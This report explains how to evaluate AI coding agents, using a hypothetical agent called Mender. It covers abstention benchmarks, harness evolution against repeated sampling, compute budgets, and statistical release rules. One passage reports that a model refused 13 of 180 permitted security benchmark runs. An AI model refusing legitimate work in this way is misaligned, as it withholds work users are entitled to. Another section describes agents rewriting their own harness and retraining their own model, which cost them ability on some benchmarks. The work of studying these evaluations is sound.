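| Original, told to abstain when appropriate | 41 | 38 | 28 |
| Evolved on the first 20 pairs only | 46 | 43 | 36 |
| Evolved with extra pairs not aimed at failures | 48 | 45 | 39 |
| Evolved with extra pairs aimed at the original harness's failures | 47 | 45 | 44 |
| HERA | 50 | 46 | 42 |

Telling the agent to abstain produced four more correct abstentions but three fewer completed tasks, and the agent passed one fewer pair than before. Measuring only abstention would have shown an improvement.

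HERA's gain of 13 pairs is unlikely to be luck. If the two harnesses differed on 25 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a gain or loss of about five. The five extra completed tasks are less certain, so the evidence is stronger that completion did not fall than that it rose.

The separate rates would not have been enough to work out the paired result. HERA's agent missed 10 abstentions and 14 completions. If no pair had contained both kinds of miss, it would have failed 24 pairs and passed 36. If all 10 missed abstentions had been in pairs where it also missed the completion, it would have passed 46. The difference between these totals is nearly as large as the whole gain.

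Multiplying the two rates is no more reliable for estimating how many pairs an agent passes. It predicts 38 pairs for HERA, which passed 42, so on HERA-Bench success on one half of a pair tended to go with success on the other. On AgentAbstain, success on the two halves was slightly negatively correlated.

Luo and colleagues stress that HERA came first on abstention and completion. But on paired success it solved 42 pairs, while the method that kept targeting the original harness's failures solved 44. The difference could easily be chance, but it means the held-out test shows no benefit from updating the targets every round. HERA did beat that method by 39 pairs to 34 on the full practice pool. However, HERA had generated 30 of those 50 pairs for its own harness to practise on, so the comparison favoured it.

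The researchers then ran the finished harness with 19 other models, without adapting it. All of them improved on both measures, by an average of 15.3 points on abstention and 12.5 on pairs, or about nine tasks and seven or eight pairs. GPT-6 Astra went from 42 pairs to 48. This is a better test of transfer between models than the test of the Mendel Gödel Machine's harness, because that test reused the practice tasks.

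Completion varied more, rising for 10 of the 19 models, staying the same for three and falling for six, with an average gain of two tasks. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the evolved harness led to eight more correct abstentions but two fewer completed tasks, and only one more pair. The evolved harness also cost about twice as much to run as the original (the median over 14 models), and the researchers did not test the original on the same budget.

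### Whether the gain depends on the generator

The same pipeline generated HERA's practice pairs and the first drafts of its test pairs. A harness could have learned how this pipeline makes tasks impossible rather than when to stop.

Luo and colleagues tested agents in domains separate from the practice themes, so facts and procedures from practice should not help. They also reviewed and revised every test pair by hand. They clarified requests, checked that the records and restrictions were plausible, ran a solution for the possible version, and looked for ways round the obstacle in the version meant to be impossible.

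Both precautions are worthwhile, but neither fully answers the objection. According to the paper's appendix, keeping tasks separate does not guarantee separate domains. That would need its own overlap checks, and the paper reports no results from such checks. The manual review should have removed mislabelled and implausible pairs, but realistic pairs can still carry the generator's habits. In the weather example, the forecast tool returns an error saying that a required field is unavailable and that the problem is not recoverable. If many impossible tasks contain such a message, a harness could gain a lot by stopping whenever one appears. This rule would work in every domain and with all 19 models, but it would fail on real software that returns an empty field instead of an error.

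The published description of the harness is somewhat reassuring because the improvements it lists are general ideas. Successive versions added ways to distinguish gaps the agent can fill from those it cannot, compare sources, check constraints together, and verify permissions and privacy limits. The description cannot show how much each contributed to the gain.

A direct check would be to add solvable tasks in which the same error message concerns something irrelevant, such as Sunday's chance of rain in a question about Saturday. An agent that had learned to stop at the message would fail these tasks. HERA's pipeline could supply them, since it already makes irrelevant changes to confirm its labels.

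Running the original and evolved harnesses on AgentAbstain would be a broader check, because AgentAbstain comes from another team's generator and tests a kind of failure that HERA-Bench leaves out. HERA never alters the request, so its pairs cannot show whether an agent notices vague instructions when the tools and data would otherwise be sufficient. Luo and colleagues cite AgentAbstain but report no results on it. For now, their experiment is good evidence that the harness recognises obstacles in new subject areas when those obstacles resemble the ones used to evolve it.

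### Building pairs for Mender

Mender's developers can apply HERA's method to real bug reports. Suppose a report says that exported totals should follow the format in a certain document. To make the unfixable version, the developers delete the document and leave the report unchanged. They then have to check whether the format survives elsewhere, such as in a test or in the project's history. To make a decoy, they delete an unrelated document instead. They should also include some reports that lack essential details, since real users often forget them.

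Half of the tasks in a set of pairs are impossible, which is probably a far larger share than Mender will meet in use. When impossible tasks are rarer, users can trust a stop less. HERA's agent wrongly abstained on one of the 60 possible tasks. If 5% of Mender's reports are unfixable and it behaves like HERA's agent, then out of 1,000 reports it would stop correctly on about 42 and wrongly on about 16. But one wrong stop in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.7%, which would mean about 73 wrong stops, more than the number of correct ones. The 400 ordinary reports can give a better estimate of this rate, because all are fixable and any stop is a mistake.

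The developers also need enough pairs to support the claim that Mender 2 is at most 2 percentage points worse than Mender 1. If the versions are equally good but have different results on a fifth of the pairs, the developers would need about 3,100 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger loss with 95% confidence. About 500 pairs would be enough for a margin of 5 points. Unless the developers can automate most of the pair building, they should state the 5-point margin in the claim.

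## Testing at fixed and varied compute budgets

Mender 2 may repair more reports than Mender 1 only because it spends more on each one. In the claim about Mender, both versions are therefore limited to 2 dollars per report, much as AIDE² and FrontierCS 2 limit their agents. But this tests the gain at only one budget. At 10 dollars, Mender 1 might be able to afford enough attempts to catch up. Or the gain might appear only at 10 dollars, because Mender 2 begins with a long analysis that uses up a smaller budget. Developers therefore need to compare the versions at several budgets, with the same limit for both each time, to find out where the gain holds.

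### What to count

Every way of measuring a budget favours some agents over others. Money is closest to what users care about, but prices change. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks for about $40,000. They note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

Token counts don't change with prices, but a token from a large model counts the same as one from a small model. At September 2025 prices, a run that read a million tokens and wrote 100,000 cost $22.50 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $2.25 with GPT-5. On the leaderboard, Opus 4.1 had one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost on only one. Publishing token counts as well as costs lets readers redo the comparison when prices change.

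A time limit favours agents that make several attempts at once, since five parallel attempts take about as long as one but use about five times as much compute. A limit on the number of tool runs favours agents that think for a long time between actions or combine many commands in one script.

A test that compares agent harnesses should use the same model in each. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, one web agent cost $1,577 to test and another cost $171, with accuracy only two percentage points apart. The first agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and the second on GPT-5, so the model may account for much of the ninefold cost difference, which they present as an effect of the harness.

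The agents also need the same information. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that agents shown their remaining budget chose different strategies and got better results with fewer resources. Mender's developers should tell both versions about the 2-dollar cap or tell neither.

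### Four ways to spend five attempts

Wang and colleagues tested whether harness evolution makes better use of compute than trying again. They gave each of four methods five attempts at every one of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All four started with the same harness, whose only tool was for running commands.

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement gives each new attempt a summary of the one before.
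- Harness evolution runs every task once per round and rewrites the shared harness between rounds.
- Harness scaling also rewrites the harness between attempts, but separately for each task.

In one version of the experiment, the methods had no access to the benchmark's unit tests. In parallel sampling, the model judged its own attempts, while the other methods returned their last attempt. In the other version, the methods used the tests to guide revisions and pick out successful attempts. The table shows averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, each run twice.

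| Method | Without tests | With tests, single answer | With tests, any of the five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

The first row shows the noise between two measurements of the same harness, which for GPT-5.4 mini were 59.4% and 56.9%. The difference between 68.2% and 67.4% therefore means little on its own. Without tests, harness evolution did not measurably improve scores on average, and with GPT-5.4 the score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

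The gap between 82.0% and 69.7% exaggerates the advantage of sampling. The tests pick a passing attempt for each task if there is one, while the evolved harness gets a single try. The last column is fairer, and there harness evolution is only three points behind parallel sampling. (The last column is also safer for the other two methods. By the paper's description, they too return any attempt that passed, which should make their last two columns equal.)

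The edits to the shared harness looked sensible. They added instructions to produce output early, copy fragile files before changing them and check the task's requirements before finishing. In harness scaling, many edits recorded facts about one task, such as which version of a program to install. Wang and colleagues point out that a competent agent can often rediscover such facts during a single attempt, so storing them saves time but rarely turns a failure into a success. A stable group of hard tasks remained unsolved.

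Wang and colleagues also doubled the budget for Claude Opus 4.6. With tests, ten parallel attempts solved 88.7% of tasks, up from 84.8% with five, while the evolved harness's single-answer score rose only from 73.0% to 73.6%. Without tests, no method gained more than half a point from the larger budget. On the 34 tasks kept out of the search, five rounds had produced no average gain. After ten rounds, Opus scored 63.0% on these tasks, compared with 63.3% for the starting harness.

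### Choosing an attempt without the true tests

One objection is that the 82.0% can't be achieved in practice, because nobody has the true tests for a new task. When a user reports a bug, for example, the tests that will confirm the fix usually don't exist.

The results without tests partly address this. When the model had to judge its own attempts, sampling added 4.1 points instead of 14.4, but it still beat harness evolution. However, that harness had also evolved without tests, whereas developers normally have tests for their practice tasks and lack them only once the agent is in use.

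The experiment with separate search and test tasks matches that situation, but it compares only the starting and evolved harnesses, with one attempt each. Wang and colleagues say the other three methods do not apply there because they produce nothing reusable. But parallel sampling can be tested on new tasks without producing anything reusable. The starting harness could have made five attempts at each of the 34 tasks and chosen among them without tests. That would have been the most useful comparison for a developer deciding whether to pay for a search.

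Other agents also find it hard to choose among their own attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduced General AgentBench, which combines search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks and gives agents one large set of tools for all of them. Making four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved at least once by about half on average. The answers that agents chose improved much less, and in some cases got worse as the number of attempts grew. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge did not help, since it was generally less accurate than the models were at judging their own work.

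Mender 1 has an advantage over these agents because most projects come with some visible tests, which can rule out patches that break existing features. Under the claim, Mender 1 may use these tests to choose among its attempts. If the developers forbade this, Mender 2 would be compared with a weaker system than the one users already have.

### When a search pays for itself

A second objection is that developers pay for a harness once, while repeated sampling costs money on every task. If one attempt costs $1, making five attempts instead of one adds $4 per task. If a search costs $2,000 and produces a harness that does as well in one attempt as the old one does in five, it pays for itself after

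$$\frac{2000}{4} = 500 \text{ tasks}$$

After 5,000 tasks, the developers would have saved $18,000. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a similar point about models, whose training costs can be spread over later use.

The calculation changes if the two options differ in quality. Let *C* be the cost of the search, *d* the saving per task, *q* the difference in success rate in favour of sampling, and *v* the value of a solved task. The number of tasks needed to break even is then

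$$n = \frac{C}{d - qv}$$

Suppose sampling solves 5 percentage points more tasks than the evolved harness, and each solved task is worth $40. The harness saves $4 per task but loses an average of $2 per task by solving fewer, so it takes 1,000 tasks to recover the cost of the search. If a solved task is worth $80 or more, the harness never recovers that cost.

An evolved harness can also cost more to run. RRSI's harness used 55% more tokens than the original, and HERA's cost about twice as much. If the new harness costs $2 per task instead of $1, the saving per task falls to $3 and the break-even point rises from 500 tasks to 667. The harness has to stay useful for all 667 tasks to break even, and it may not when developers switch models every few months.

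Wang and colleagues leave the compute used to edit the harness out of their budgets because, they say, it is small and including it would only strengthen their conclusion. This is reasonable for tasks used in the search, but it doesn't answer the objection that the editing compute per task shrinks as the harness is reused on later tasks. Reuse helps only if the gain transfers, though, and on the 34 new tasks the evolved harness was no better than the original.

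The search for Mender cost 6,000 dollars. If Mender 1 could match Mender 2's repair rate by spending 2 dollars per report on retries, and Mender 2 needed 1.20 dollars per report, the saving of 0.80 dollars per report would cover the cost of the search after 7,500 reports.

### Long games, where rewriting the harness helped

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench left little room for a better harness to improve results, so they also used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which are long and require the agent to work out both the rules and the goal. To score each level, the human's number of actions is divided by the agent's and the result is squared, with a cap slightly above human performance. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a human therefore scores 25%.

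The researchers compared sequential refinement with harness scaling under a limit of 2,000 game actions. Both started from VISTA, a strong existing harness for these games, with its memory turned off. With Claude Opus 4.8, the score was 43.3 when the harness stayed fixed and 77.5 when the agent could rewrite it. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1 and 38.2. Agents gained most from writing small tools, such as one for comparing two screens. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols. It cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could write only notes, and all six in 256 actions when it could also write tools.

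These gains are large, but they do not show transfer, because the agent adapted its harness to each game while playing it and nobody tested the adapted harness on another game. The budgets were also equal only in the number of game actions. Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times. These runs did not count towards the limit, so the winning method may have used more tokens and money.

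EdgeBench, the other set of games, had a 12-hour time limit instead, so an agent that stopped to rewrite its harness could lose playing time. Gains there were smaller. The average over five games rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, and most of the GPT-5.4 gain came from a single theme-park game.

### Plotting score against cost

A curve of score against compute budget shows how many tasks an agent solves at each budget. If the curve is still rising at the highest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent could achieve with more compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in 2026 that evaluators should publish such curves instead of single scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the example of a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30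 million tokens.

AISI found that the compute an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, at least in cybersecurity and software. A tight budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On short cybersecurity tasks, the best models had an 80% success rate on work that takes a person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and on work that takes about 14 hours when given 50 million. If Mender 2's main improvement is in long repairs, a low cap could hide it completely.

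McFadyen and colleagues, most of them from AISI, measured the curves for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran each task five times in each condition. When a conversation grew long, a summary replaced its earlier parts so that the agent could continue. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the top of the usual published range to the researchers' limit.

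| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Gain in points | Ten short attempts overtake one long one at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 219,000 |
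| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 23,000 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The coding gains are small, while AISI's post reports a rise of about 25% on the same two coding benchmarks, because the two comparisons start from different budgets. The post starts from 1 million tokens, whereas the paper starts from the most generous published budgets, by which point most of the benefit had already come.

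### Why some curves rise and others fall

Li and colleagues found that running agents for longer often stopped helping or made them worse, which also seems to contradict AISI's findings. But the two teams drew their curves differently. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI counted a task as solved once an agent submitted a correct answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one, so their curves could never fall. When they counted only the first or last submission, in runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

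Li and colleagues instead started a new run at each budget and told the agent to continue whenever it tried to finish early. This setup makes it possible for an agent to lose a correct answer, and many did, switching between right and wrong on the same task as the budget grew. Their largest budgets were also much smaller. Qwen3-235B's search scores levelled off at about 112,000 tokens of conversation. Summaries of earlier work and advice from a stronger model raised scores, but they still levelled off.

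So a larger budget makes an agent more likely to find a correct answer at some point, but not necessarily more likely to return it. Users receive only the final answer, so Mender's developers should score the last patch in each run. They should also let the agent end each run itself, as it would in ordinary use.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* varied how much models reasoned before acting. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, more reasoning left accuracy the same or lowered it. The paper's abstract describes accuracy as lower in most cases, but the 21 include ties. If more reasoning were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, and there were no ties, at least 21 of the 36 combinations would fail to improve about one time in five. The result is therefore good evidence that extra reasoning didn't reliably help these agents, but only weak evidence that it harmed them.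 The models date from 2025, and the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

### When the curves cross

Two agents' curves can cross, so one is better at a low budget and the other at a high one. Suppose Mender 2 reads the whole project before it edits anything. At 50 cents per report, it often runs out of money and repairs 20% of reports, while Mender 1 repairs 30%. At 2 dollars, Mender 2 leads by 56% to 50%. At 10 dollars, Mender 1 catches up through retries, and both repair about 60%. Testing at only one of these budgets could make Mender 2 look worse, better or no different.

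Crossings occur in practice. On FrontierCS 2, the leading agent changes with the money allowed per run, and on AutoResearchExam it changes with the time allowed. McFadyen and colleagues also found crossings between ways of using the same model, as the last column of the table shows. On HealthBench's medical questions, ten short attempts beat one long attempt when the total budget was only 23,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget helped only above 23 million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to finish the repair. These comparisons count ten attempts as a success if any one of them is correct, so an agent that had to choose which answer to submit would benefit less from splitting its budget.

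When a test includes many agents, a chart of score against cost can show which are worth considering. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent, or mixture of agents, scores higher for the same money. For example, suppose one agent costs $1 per task and solves 40% of tasks, and another costs $3 and solves 60%. Splitting the tasks evenly between them costs an average of $2 per task and solves 50%, so a $2 agent that solves 48% is not on the frontier. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. Lucky runs can place an agent on the frontier, so testers should repeat the best runs. *The Capability Frontier* corrects for this bias.

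Mender's developers could test at 50 cents, 2 dollars and 10 dollars. If neither version is told its budget, they can run each one with a 10-dollar cap, record its patch and spending as it works, and use the same runs to get the results at the lower caps. If the versions are told their budgets, the developers need separate runs for each budget, because an agent told it has only 50 cents may work differently. The claim is about the 2-dollar budget, so the result at that budget should decide whether Mender 2 passes, and the developers should say so before they see the results.

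They should also compare how much each version spends on reports that both repair. Mender 2's average cost could rise because it spends more on the same repairs, or because it keeps working on harder reports that Mender 1 gave up on early. Only the second reason would justify raising the cap. Redwood Research draws the same distinction when asking why AI systems have been using more compute.

### Whether an agent can foresee running out of money

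An agent with a fixed budget should stop early if it can tell that the budget won't be enough. This is a form of abstention, but the right decision depends on how much money remains as well as on the task.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can make this judgement. They let each agent work without a limit and recorded the resources each step used. They then replayed the record up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible within the budget. This method keeps the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the work. The tests covered five models in four settings: block-pushing puzzles, searches for information, real bug reports, and running a simulated warehouse.

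In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that ended in failure, they still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of their warnings came in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little of the budget. The best agents were not reliably the best at estimating, so getting better at repairs would not imply getting better at estimating.

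Even late warnings had some value. Stopping each run at the first prediction of failure would have saved the models between 28% and 64% of the tokens they used on failed runs, while lowering overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For example, if every run used the same number of tokens and 40% of runs failed, saving half the tokens on failed runs would cut total token use by 20%. If success also fell from 60% to 57%, the tokens used per solved task would drop by about 16%. The real saving would be smaller, because Lin and colleagues did not subtract the tokens needed to ask for an estimate at every step.

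Lin and colleagues also trained small models to estimate better. On the puzzles, a Qwen model's accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its ranges for the remaining cost were still poor, containing the true value only 47% of the time. On a different kind of task, trained models scored 17% to 36% of what they had reached on the original task. Lin and colleagues conclude that the skill is largely specific to the task. That may be right, but scores on searches and puzzles are not directly comparable. Measuring how much of the gain transferred would require each model's score on the new task before training, which the paper does not give.

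Mender's developers could use the same replay method. They would let Mender 2 work on a sample of reports without a cap and record the cost of each successful repair. If a repair cost $3.10, they would replay the first $1.50 of work and tell Mender 2 that it had 50 cents left. Mender 2 should then stop, because the rest of the repair cost $1.60. If the repair cost $1.80, Mender 2 should continue from the same point, because the rest cost only 30 cents. The sample should contain both kinds of repair, for the same reason that the abstention test uses matched pairs.

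## Reading the results together and deciding

After the five tests, Mender's developers have to decide whether to replace Mender 1 with Mender 2. Some results may favour Mender 1 and others Mender 2, so the developers need a rule for combining them and an estimate of how much of each difference could be due to chance.

### Why one average misleads

Averaging the results, the simplest way to combine them, can hide a decline in one measure. Suppose Mender 2's repair rate on reports is 10 percentage points higher than Mender 1's, but its pass rate on the matched pairs that test abstention is 6 points lower. The average rises by 2 points, so a team that looked only at the average would release an agent that is worse at deciding when to stop.

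The tests may also use different scales. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers code, web pages, office work and security, and reports no overall average because the scales differ. Hidden tests grade the code. On web tasks, each failed check subtracts points from a full score, and one fatal failure reduces the score to zero. Office scores combine fixed checks with a language model's judgement, in proportions that vary by task. Each security task has its own scoring program. A score of 70 on web pages therefore doesn't mean the same as a score of 70 on security.

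Of the seven models with published scores in the CodeBuddy Code harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on code, web pages and office work but lowest on security. An equal-weight average would have put GLM-5.2 first, with 73.7 against 72.3 for Claude Opus 4.8. Office scores differed by only 5 points between the best and worst models, while web scores differed by 21, so web pages would have influenced the ranking far more than office work.

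Opus 4.8 also refused 13 of its 180 security runs in the other harness, Claude Code. The published score averages over all runs, including refusals, so it reflects both the model's skill at security work and its willingness to do it. Cai and colleagues report the refusals separately, so readers can tell the two apart.

The case for a single index is that a team can release only one version. Whoever chooses has to weigh repairs against mistakes somehow, and stated weights are easier to criticise than unstated ones. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give such an index. If *D*<sub>s</sub> is the change in score on test *s*, and *w*<sub>s</sub> is a weight that the team chose beforehand, then

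$$U = \sum_s w_s D_s$$

The weights add up to 1. If the tests use different measures, the team must first convert them to a common unit.

For Mender, that unit could be money. Suppose a repaired report is worth 40 dollars, and a run that alters files outside the project does 4,000 dollars of damage. Six more repairs per 100 reports are worth 240 dollars. If the share of damaging runs rose by 0.1 percentage points, the extra damage would average 400 dollars per 100 reports, and Mender 2 would be the worse agent. But a rise that small takes tens of thousands of runs to detect, so the index would depend mainly on a number that the developers can't measure. An index is more useful for choosing between versions that have already met separate limits on safety and abstention.

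### Gains beside losses in RSI-Env

RSI-Env is an environment in which an agent can train its own model and rewrite its own harness. Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) started with the open model Qwen3.8-27B in a minimal harness and allowed each run ten rounds of up to three hours each. A controller outside the agent's reach accepted any new version that ran properly, whatever its score.

In one run, the agent's instructions were to use knowledge more accurately and preserve its other abilities, and they did not name a benchmark. The agent first rewrote its harness. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them.

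| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 500 | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 198 | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (solved at least once in three attempts) | 89 | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Average of the four | – | 53.2% | 53.3% |

The agent became more accurate on factual questions, reaching 85.0% on SimpleQA with the new harness and 88.0% after training. But it lost 12.2 points on GPQA Diamond, and the average of the four scores barely changed.

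The gain on SimpleQA (30 more correct answers) and the loss on GPQA Diamond (24 fewer) are probably too large to be chance. If 20% of the SimpleQA answers and 40% of the GPQA answers switched between right and wrong, both differences would be about three times what chance typically produces. The loss on Terminal-Bench is less certain because it is only six tasks.

Other runs had similar trade-offs. Of the 12 runs that received no benchmark feedback, 11 scored higher on at least one of the four benchmarks and all 12 scored lower on at least one, although many of these changes were small.

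Further rounds of improvement can also damage abilities gained in earlier ones. Xu took a harness that GPT-5.6 Sol had evolved on five benchmarks and continued the process on a sixth. The average score on the original five fell by only 2.7 points, but the score on GAIA2, the phone-app benchmark, fell from 47 to 38. The last edit had added a rule that made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible to complete. The process included some old tasks to catch this kind of damage, but those used in the last update included none from that category.

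### What 30 mathematics problems can establish

The AIME score in the table rose by 13 points, from 16 problems to 20. In another run, which Qu and colleagues highlight in their abstract, it rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, a gain of one problem. They say each score is an average over three attempts at every problem.

Repeating the problems removes only part of the chance in a result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's answers, which change from one attempt to the next, from the noise in the choice of questions. If two agents each make *k* attempts at the same *n* problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

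$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_A^2/k}{n}}$$

where σ<sub>Q</sub>² is the variance due to the choice of questions and σ<sub>A</sub>² the variance due to the answers. More attempts reduce only the second term.

By Wang's rule of thumb, the two variances add up to about 0.25 when success rates are near 50%. On another mathematics benchmark, the noise from the questions was typically less than half the noise from the answers. If σ<sub>Q</sub> is exactly half of σ<sub>A</sub> here, σ<sub>Q</sub>² is 0.05 and σ<sub>A</sub>² is 0.20. For 30 problems, the standard error is then 9.1 points with one attempt per problem, 6.2 with three, and 4.1 with unlimited attempts.

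With three attempts, a 95% interval would extend about 12 points either way, which is just narrow enough to establish a gain of 13 points but far too wide to establish a gain of one problem. More attempts would measure the agents' performance on these 30 problems more precisely. But even with unlimited attempts, the margin for how they would do on other problems would be 8 points, because these 30 might happen to suit one of the agents.

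The scores also don't look like averages of three attempts. On AIME's 30 questions, such an average could be any multiple of 1/90, and only a third of those are also multiples of 1/30. Yet all 13 AIME scores in the main results, including the original agent's, are multiples of 1/30, which would happen by chance about once in 1.6 million. The SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond scores show the same pattern. The scores may come from a single attempt per question or from a majority vote over three. With a single attempt, the margin of error on AIME would be 18 points, and even the 13-point gain could be chance.

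### Tasks, attempts and improvement runs

A tester can repeat an experiment with more tasks, more attempts at the same tasks, or more runs of the process that improved the agent, depending on which question they want to answer.

| What the tester adds | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| More tasks, with both versions on each | Would the new version also do better on other tasks of this kind? |
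| More attempts by the same two agents | Is the new version better on these tasks, or was it lucky? |
| More runs of the improvement process | Would the process produce a better agent again? |

When both versions attempt the same tasks, only the tasks where their results differ help show which version is better. McNemar's test calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if each of those tasks were decided by a coin toss. In the earlier example of 100 reports, Mender 2 alone repaired 12 and Mender 1 alone repaired 4. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven 7.7% of the time, so the gain of 8 points narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

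Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies between runs. They ran 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Making the model always choose its most likely next token did not remove the variation. In one example, two runs had identical reasoning for the first 93 tokens, then differed by a few words. One run put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched more widely and fixed the bug.

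They calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. These figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they apply to claims about SWE-bench Verified, not to claims about bug reports in general. A team with a limited number of runs is better off using them on new tasks, which reduce both kinds of noise. Repeats are useful when good tasks are scarce or when users need consistent results. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts.

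Anyone claiming that a method improves agents needs to run the improvement process more than once, but a developer deciding whether to release one finished agent does not. The single runs in RSI-Env show how particular agents changed, but not what its process usually produces. Across Xu's three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.38 points, but the GAIA2 score had a standard deviation of 5.1. One of the three evolution runs cost $203 and the others $624 and $650, because the evolved harnesses differed in how well they reused text that the provider had already processed.

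Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation, as *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, warns about its own results. With three runs from a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the measured one, so Xu's measured 0.38 points could reflect a true value of more than 2.

### How many tasks a test needs

The number of tasks a paired test needs depends on the size of the gain and on how often the two versions have different outcomes. Let *d* be the true gain and ψ the share of tasks on which the outcomes differ. For a 5% two-sided significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real gain), the number is

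$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

With a gain of 5 points and different outcomes on 20% of tasks, this comes to about 626.

| Outcomes that differ | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tasks | 870 | 312 | 77 |
| 20% of tasks | 1,742 | 626 | 155 |
| 30% of tasks | 2,614 | 940 | 234 |

A test on Mender's 400 sealed reports would detect a true gain of 5 points only about 61% of the time. If it found no clear gain, the developers wouldn't know whether Mender 2 was no better or the test was too small.

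The problem is worse because the developers claim "at least 5 percentage points more" repairs, so the whole interval would have to lie above 5 points. With 626 reports, this is likely only if the true gain is about 10 points. So before they open the held-out set, the developers change the claim to say only that Mender 2 repairs more reports. They also collect another 240 reports from new projects, for a total of 640.

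### Setting the rule in advance

The decision rule should require a gain in ability and set a maximum loss on the safety and abstention tests. It should also state the compute budget and how the developers will handle multiple comparisons.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the maximum loss, or margin, as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, fixed before anyone sees the data. It uses 2 points for accuracy and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes are serious. *Operon-S1* (2026), which tests a system that helps biomedical agents decide what to do next, instead bases the margin on how much scores vary between runs. A noisier benchmark therefore allows a larger loss, which would be hard to justify to users.

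The developers also have to decide what to do when the evidence is weak. Under a non-inferiority test, they release Mender 2 only if the results rule out a loss larger than the margin. If they instead released it unless the results proved that the loss exceeded the margin, almost any agent would pass a small or noisy test, because such a test rarely proves anything.

Zhang and colleagues calculate how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the true loss is 20 points, the margin is 5 and the standard error is 10. A team that waits for proof of harm would release the new version 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for a team that requires non-inferiority. In a simulation with 32 separate tests, one of which had a loss 0.2 points beyond the margin, the rates were 99.7% and 2.6%. Because that excess is so small, the 99.7% is less alarming than it looks. The first example is a better reason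 not to wait for proof of harm, since the loss there is four times the permitted amount.

A team that releases a version only if it passes every test doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. If the version is harmful on one of them, the team will release it only if that test gives a false pass, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other tests there are.

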